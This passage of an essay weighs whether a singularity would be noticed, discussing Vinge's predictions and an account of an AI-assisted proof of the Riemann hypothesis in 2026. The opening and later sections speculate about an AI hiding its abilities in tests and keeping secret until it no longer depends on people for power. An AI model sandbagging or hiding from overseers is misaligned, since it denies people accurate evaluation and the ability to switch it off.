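A system that hides an ability can't openly use it. A brilliant chess player who wants to pass for an average one has to lose games. An AI system that pretended to be bad at research would have to either forgo discoveries, which would delay the runaway, or make them in secret, which would use computing power that somebody has to pay for. People could detect the deception from a result the system shouldn't have been able to produce, or from a difference between its performance in tests and in everyday work.

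### How long each could last

A superhuman group could go unnoticed the longest, perhaps forever. It would not need to hide, no particular event would have to reveal it, and people with all the evidence could still disagree about whether it was a mind. If the man in the audience in 1982 was right, such a group has already gone unnoticed for centuries.

People have been revising their tests of machine intelligence since at least the 1960s, and if they keep doing so, they could take decades to agree that a system is superhuman. This is a milder failure than the others. People would see everything the systems did and disagree only about what to call it, so they could still prepare for the consequences.

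If the earlier calculation is roughly right, uneven ability might delay the verdict by five or ten years. The delay would be shorter if the systems were good enough at AI research to fix their own weaknesses, and longer if nobody would pay to fix the last one.

People might not recognise superior judgement for a few years in a subject with no immediate measure of performance, since a choice of research direction takes about that long to succeed or fail. Recognition could take much longer in subjects such as education, where results take a generation.

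The duration of concealment is the hardest to estimate, because a completely successful case would leave no record. A year or two seems a reasonable guess while companies replace their models every few months, since each new model would also have to hide its ability, giving testers another chance to detect it.

Private use would probably end soonest, within months. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model wants to sell it before a competitor sells something better, and has good reason to publicise it before release. Anthropic announced its unreleased model as soon as the model had proved a notable theorem.

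## Why Vinge thought it could not stay hidden, and what the Riemann proof shows

Vinge thought a singularity would be too spectacular for anyone to overlook or doubt. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens* describes a video that the science-fiction site io9 made of him answering questions at Comic-Con, and The Kurzweil Library's *When the Singularity happens, it will be ‘very obvious’* (2011) quotes some of his answers. One sign, he said, would be events in the real world that "no human has any explanation for". The other would be meeting people who said the singularity had happened and who "can demonstrably outperform you in everything you do".

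### Two signs

The first sign needs to be narrower, because there have always been things that nobody can explain. Physicists discovered superconductivity in 1911 and had no good theory of it until 1957. Nobody attributed it to a superhuman mind, because the physicists had produced it themselves by cooling mercury. An inexplicable object that somebody had clearly made, such as a machine that runs on principles no physicist recognises, would be much stronger evidence. Even then, most people would have to rely on physicists to tell them that no human could explain the machine.

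In principle, anyone can apply the second sign by testing the stranger on varied tasks, such as playing chess, mending a boiler and writing a wedding speech. The stranger has to outperform them at everything, because a chess champion could beat them at chess without being superhuman. But a child may have an older sister who outperforms them at everything, so the stranger has to be compared with the best person in each field.

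The second sign also concerns people, so it fits amplification and biomedical enhancement better than it fits a machine in a data centre. A machine could take the stranger's place, but then a lot would depend on the word "demonstrably", a condition that is easy to meet in chess and hard to meet in research strategy.

Either sign would be good evidence that a singularity had happened, but the lack of both would be weaker evidence that it hadn't, because a superhuman mind might never compete with people or do anything they found inexplicable. Vinge needed further reasons to think this unlikely, and he gave some of them in his interview with Marshall.

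### The ants

Marshall told Vinge that some people compare humans after a singularity to ants. The world's billions of ants haven't noticed us, so the singularity may already have happened without our knowing.

Vinge found the idea of an invisible singularity intriguing, and useful to novelists because it lets them set human-scale stories in a future that should be beyond their comprehension. But he expected the real singularity to be "strikingly evident", even if the comparison with ants proved apt.

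These claims can both be true, because the comparison is about how much people would understand, and people can notice something without understanding it. In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was drifting from its predicted path. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. An ant can't do anything similar, because it keeps no records and so can't tell that its surroundings differ from those of its ancestors, and it can't reason from an odd effect to a cause it has never met.

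But Le Verrier also found that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit the theory, and proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades, but it doesn't exist. Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. Le Verrier was right both times that something needed explaining, but the second time he got the cause wrong. People could similarly notice the effects of a superhuman mind and attribute them to a good decade for science, a foreign government or luck.

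The comparison has another weakness, which Vinge didn't mention. Ants had no part in making humans, but people are building AI, paying for it and testing it constantly, so they have a better chance of noticing a superhuman intelligence than ants had of noticing us.

The ant comparison is better as a warning that people might fail to recognise a singularity, since they might see all its effects and still get the cause wrong. It doesn't show that they would be unable to notice one.

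Vinge conceded that a singularity of pure AI "might be harder to perceive", especially if the machines wanted to hide it, whereas with amplification some people would know from their own experience that their minds had changed. But he saw no strong reason for the machines to be secretive, and could imagine them having "a very visible human affairs department". He expected cooperation because living costs would be low and the profit from working together very high.

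Vinge's argument works better for the period after the threshold, when he expected "spectacular physical effects" and inventions that no ordinary human understood. The motive for secrecy is strongest around the threshold itself, which is when people would most want to know. A machine that still depends on people for electricity and chips can gain from trading with them, but if they became alarmed they could switch it off. Once it had its own supplies, that risk would be smaller, but it would also have less reason to keep a human affairs department.

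### The excuse for 2070

Vinge thought people might use the idea of an invisible singularity to excuse a failed prediction. He joked to io9 that if 2070 came and nothing had happened, there would still be singularity people around, and they would tell you, "It happened and you never noticed it!" He told Marshall, more seriously, that if claims of an invisible singularity increased over the long term, he would suspect that enthusiasts were defending themselves because there had been no singularity.

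Their defence can't be supported by evidence, because no observation can favour an invisible singularity over no singularity if the world would look exactly the same either way.

The enthusiasts could still make it sound as if the evidence had shifted in their favour. Suppose someone today gives a 60 per cent chance to an obvious singularity by 2070, 5 per cent to an invisible one and 35 per cent to none. If 2070 arrives without an obvious singularity, the invisible singularity rises to 12.5 per cent and no singularity rises to 87.5 per cent. Both are two and a half times as likely as before, so the ratio between them is still 5 to 35, and it will not change as long as they predict the same things.

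None of this proves that an invisible singularity is impossible. Vinge's remark is partly about the motives of disappointed enthusiasts, who could still be right by accident.

The objection doesn't apply to the many versions of the idea that do predict something. A company with a secret superhuman model would have to buy chips for it, and a model that hid its abilities might slip up. The Kurzweil Library followed its report of Vinge's answers with a joke conspiracy theory in which a hard takeoff had already happened underground and the superintelligence was slowly leaking out, like radioactivity from Fukushima. Even this theory is better than the excuse for 2070, because one could look for the leak.

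Altman's claim in July 2026 was about progress that everybody could see, and people disagreed about what to call it, so it is not an example of what Vinge suspected either.

### Six weeks in the autumn

Vinge gave Marshall one example of an unmistakable singularity. If it came through amplification, he said, a person might get up one day with a proof of the Riemann conjecture and find it as easy as "balancing your cheque book" had recently been.

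The conjecture, which most mathematicians call the Riemann hypothesis, concerns the zeta function, which starts as the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … and extends to nearly all complex numbers *s*. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that these other points all have real part 1/2, and so lie on a single line. Their positions control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate for the number of primes below 10^30 is wrong by at most about one part in five trillion.

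In August 2026, an unreleased Anthropic model improved the known result on how many of these zeros lie on the line. Anthropic said at the time that it didn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis, along with a generalisation. The proof took another route, so the August remark may well have been correct about those techniques, but it wasn't a forecast of when somebody would find a different method.

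The other route came from a version of the hypothesis for equations over finite number systems, which mathematicians had proved long before. In the late 1960s Sergei Stepanov found a simple way to put an upper limit on the number of solutions to such an equation. He built a polynomial with a zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeated zeros separately, so if it vanishes *M* times over at each solution, there can be at most *D*/*M* solutions. The repeated zeros make the limit tight, but producing them requires differentiation, and whole numbers can't be differentiated.

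In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the search for a substitute. Alpöge guided the search from a simple test case to the right setting. There he and Claude examined chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, with each link imitating one repetition of a zero. For a sum over prime powers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of about √*X* links. Alpöge expected this line alone to astonish other mathematicians. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

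His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, so the work on the proof took about six weeks, and it included many false starts.

Almost no one had predicted it. Forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected a proof in about 2035, and in July they had expected one in the 2040s, though Mowshowitz notes that many of them don't keep their forecasts up to date. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI together might manage it by 2050. The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026) reports that Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, said, "I really did not see this coming at all", and doubted that any human had been about to find a proof.

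For four days after the Riemann hypothesis was proved, public forecasts still put a proof years away. Mowshowitz describes a forecast in which Claude put the probability of a proof within about 40 days at 0.05 per cent and called any estimate above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated. He thought Claude's biggest mistake was failing to consider that someone might be asking because the proof already existed.

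Alpöge explained the delay by writing that he had a constraint to respect and had discussed it with Anthropic's leadership. The company's shares had begun trading the day before the announcement, and he acknowledged that people could take a cynical view of the timing. Vinge considered whether superhuman minds would have a motive for secrecy, but the people who own a system may also have one.

### Checking without understanding

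Alpöge released the proof only in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every deduction. It filled 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. He explained that he had not yet mastered all the mathematics, and that a written version would be more than 250,000 pages of unreadable "slop". Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later admitted that page count was a joke. The real document had about 60,000 pages.

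The checks went quickly. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all the files had compiled by that afternoon, and that an independently written checker then accepted the whole proof in under half an hour. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, announced in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) that they had "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the announcement.

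They had checked that experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, that the files compiled, that the final theorem was exactly that statement, and that several separate programs accepted the proof. Two of those programs have themselves been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

None of the checks requires anyone to follow the argument. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) points out that the proof was certified without a complete version that people could read. In one dispute, a critic noticed that a condition which should have expressed a geometric fact was defined in the code as "True", and concluded that the proof was an empty tautology. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, rebuilt the files, which took 52 hours, and traced the nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems that the result depends on.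 The trivial condition was among them, but Schiller found no step that extracted any information from it. A proof can include a pointless true statement and still be valid. Schiller answered the objection without claiming to understand the mathematics of the proof.

Meanwhile, people tried to make the proof readable. By 22 November, Rubinstein (2026) had a 265-page guide in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, but it relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a rewritten proof. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. The mathematician Paul-Olivier Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, still didn't find it elegant, and noted that more than 2,000 further edits had barely shortened it.

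By the end of the month there was a complete written account, *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026), which follows Sernau's arrangement for about 700 pages and doesn't rely on any of the code. If a zero lay off the line, the error in a certain weighted count of primes would sometimes exceed a particular size. Liu shows that it never does for large numbers, by bounding the same determinant from above and below and comparing the two bounds. Most of the 700 pages establish those bounds. AI models helped with the drafting and the reasoning.

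Writing the proof out doesn't make it obvious. Tao (2026) had ranked it the least "digested" of three results that appeared on the same day, and expected the digestion to take some time (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Official recognition will take even longer, because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, requires publication, then at least two years' wait and general acceptance by mathematicians (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

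On the same day, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford professor, posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, written without AI. One specialist had already spent months on it, whereas people with AI models took about eight hours to report problems in it (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

### What Vinge had pictured

In Vinge's example, a person's own mind has grown so much that a problem that defeated everyone for a century and a half feels as easy as household accounts. Alpöge, by contrast, was still trying to learn the proof he had. He had gained an extraordinarily able collaborator, but the mathematics was no easier for him than before. His case is closer to the pure AI path than to amplification, and Vinge had admitted that a singularity on that path might be harder to perceive.

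The proof was also probably not obvious to Claude. A mind that found it as easy as balancing a cheque book would probably not have needed 17 million lines when 76,000 were enough. Formal proofs are long because they leave nothing out, but the 76,000-line version is a formal proof too. Alpöge bet that most of the original would prove unnecessary.

Neither of the signs that Vinge gave io9 had appeared by December. The proof was far from an event no human can explain, since people knew how it had come about, could check each step, and had a written account within ten days. Claude also did not outperform people at everything, since even the best models were still worse than experts at judging proposals for safety research.

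By Vinge's own standards, then, superhuman minds had not arrived by November 2026 and there was no singularity. His confident prediction that people would recognise one has not been tested, because it was about what would happen if such minds arrived.

The wider argument continued after the proof. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the Riemann hypothesis was the one mathematical result people had named in advance, over three decades, as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky didn't claim that AI had reached the dangerous level. He compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent, when weapons need 90, and worried that the same process would continue. Nestor Guillen, a visiting professor of mathematics at New York University, drew nearly the opposite lesson, telling AFP that the exchanges Alpöge described showed AI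 working "more like a tool" and helped to dispel the idea of a "machine god".

This weakens Vinge's assumption that the signs would be conclusive. They would be if proofs of famous conjectures, inexplicable machines and people who outperformed everyone else all appeared within a few weeks. But the Riemann proof came by itself. By TechSpot's count, AI had now solved two of the seven Clay problems in roughly three months, so mathematicians had already begun to get used to such news. If the other signs also arrive one at a time, people will have an ordinary explanation for each, and there may never be a time when the evidence is conclusive.

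The proof is therefore weak evidence against Vinge's confidence if the takeoff is soft, and hardly any evidence if it is hard. How much it counts also depends on how the threshold is defined. Someone who thinks AI has already crossed it, because unaided human thought no longer sets the pace in mathematics, has to conclude that Vinge was wrong, since informed people still disagree about whether it has. Under Vinge's 2007 definition, AI hasn't crossed the threshold, which is why they disagree.

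Vinge's prediction held up fairly well within mathematics. Nobody overlooked the result, and people outside the field changed their expectations within days. On prediction markets, the estimated chance that someone would settle P versus NP, another Clay problem, before 2028 rose from 5 per cent to more than 50 per cent in about a week. Mowshowitz, who rarely underrates AI, thought that was an overreaction.
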